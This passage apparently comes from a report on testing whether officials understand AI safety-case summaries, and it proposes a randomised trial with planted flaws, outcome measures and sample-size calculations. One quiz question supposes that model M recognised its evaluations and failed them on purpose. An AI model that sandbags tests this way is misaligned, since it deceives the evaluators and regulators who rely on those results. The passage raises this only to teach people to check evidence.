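| Predict | Suppose M recognised the tests and failed on purpose. Which sub-claims would lose their support? | "Both 2 and 3, because each relies on M having done its best." | "Only 2, because the other test used human volunteers." |
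| Challenge | What is one important doubt that the developer has not answered? | "The volunteers attacked one simulated network. A hospital with older software might be easier to attack." | "You can't trust AI companies." |
| Revise | M now solves one of 50 new problems that closely resemble real hospital software. What should the developer change? | "It can no longer claim that M cannot provide a working attack. It could argue that its safeguards would stop one, but it would need to test them." | "Nothing, because 2% is still very low." |

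The poor answer about trusting AI companies may express a reasonable suspicion, but it would apply equally to any document and does not identify a weakness in this one. None of the good answers depends on whether the official wants M released, so supporters and opponents of AI regulation should both be able to get full marks. This would help researchers tell misunderstanding from disagreement about policy.

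### An experiment with officials

The 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues recommends testing safety-case summaries in randomised trials, without involving the people who designed them. To test the one-page summary, researchers could write a report about a fictional model in four versions and assign officials to them at random:

| | Sound argument | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Version 1 | Version 2 |
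| Full report with one-page summary | Version 3 | Version 4 |

In the flawed versions, the conclusion would cover everyone who uses the app, although all the volunteers were unskilled. The sound versions would need better evidence than M's developer has, and specialists would have to agree beforehand that the conclusion follows from that evidence.

The researchers would measure four outcomes:

- *Comprehension* is the share of officials who give good answers to at least four of the five questions. The people marking the answers should not know which version each official read.
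- *Flaw detection* is how much more often officials reject the flawed argument than the sound one. If 60% reject the flawed argument but 55% reject the sound one, most of them are objecting to everything.
- *Calibration* is how well officials' confidence matches their accuracy. They would state the chance that each answer is right. Someone who is 90% sure of all five answers and gets three right is overconfident.
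- *Trust* is how far officials would rely on the report. A good summary should widen the gap in trust between the sound and flawed versions. If it raises trust in both equally, it has only made the report more persuasive.

The number of officials needed depends mainly on how much the summary helps. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed with each layout:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

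Here p₁ is the share of officials who pass the comprehension test without the summary, and p₂ is the share who pass with it. The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The table assumes that half of officials would pass without the summary and that 35% of those invited take part, which was the response rate in the trial of briefs with US state legislators and officials.

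| Share passing with the summary | Officials per layout | Total | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 385 | 770 | 2,200 |
| 65% | 167 | 334 | 955 |
| 75% | 55 | 110 | 315 |

A rise from 50% to 65% is a reasonable target, because the very large gains in the health trials came from questions about a single displayed fact. But only half of the 334 officials in the study would read a flawed report, so the study could reliably detect an increase in the share who spot the flaw only if it were about 21 percentage points or more.

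Recruitment would be the hardest part. Even if 35% of the 535 members of the US Congress agreed to take part, the study would have only 187 participants. Researchers would probably have to include legislative staff, civil servants and state or local politicians, and report the results for each group. They might also want to test what officials remember a week later, but the trial of development briefs lost half its participants before the first follow-up. With the same loss and a 35% agreement rate, researchers would have to invite about 1,900 people to get 334 complete results.

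Running the study at training days or conferences, as Opiyo and colleagues did, would make recruitment easier and let researchers see whether participants ask colleagues or an AI assistant for the answers. Attendees may be unusually interested in AI, so their scores could overstate how well officials in general understand safety reports. Random assignment would still make the comparison between versions fair.

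Before recruiting hundreds of people, the researchers could ask 10 or 20 officials to read a draft and explain each claim aloud. Most of the interview and focus-group studies that Sharp and colleagues reviewed were about that size. The researchers could not tell from so few readers which version works better, but they could discover that a question is confusing or that everyone finds a planted flaw immediately.
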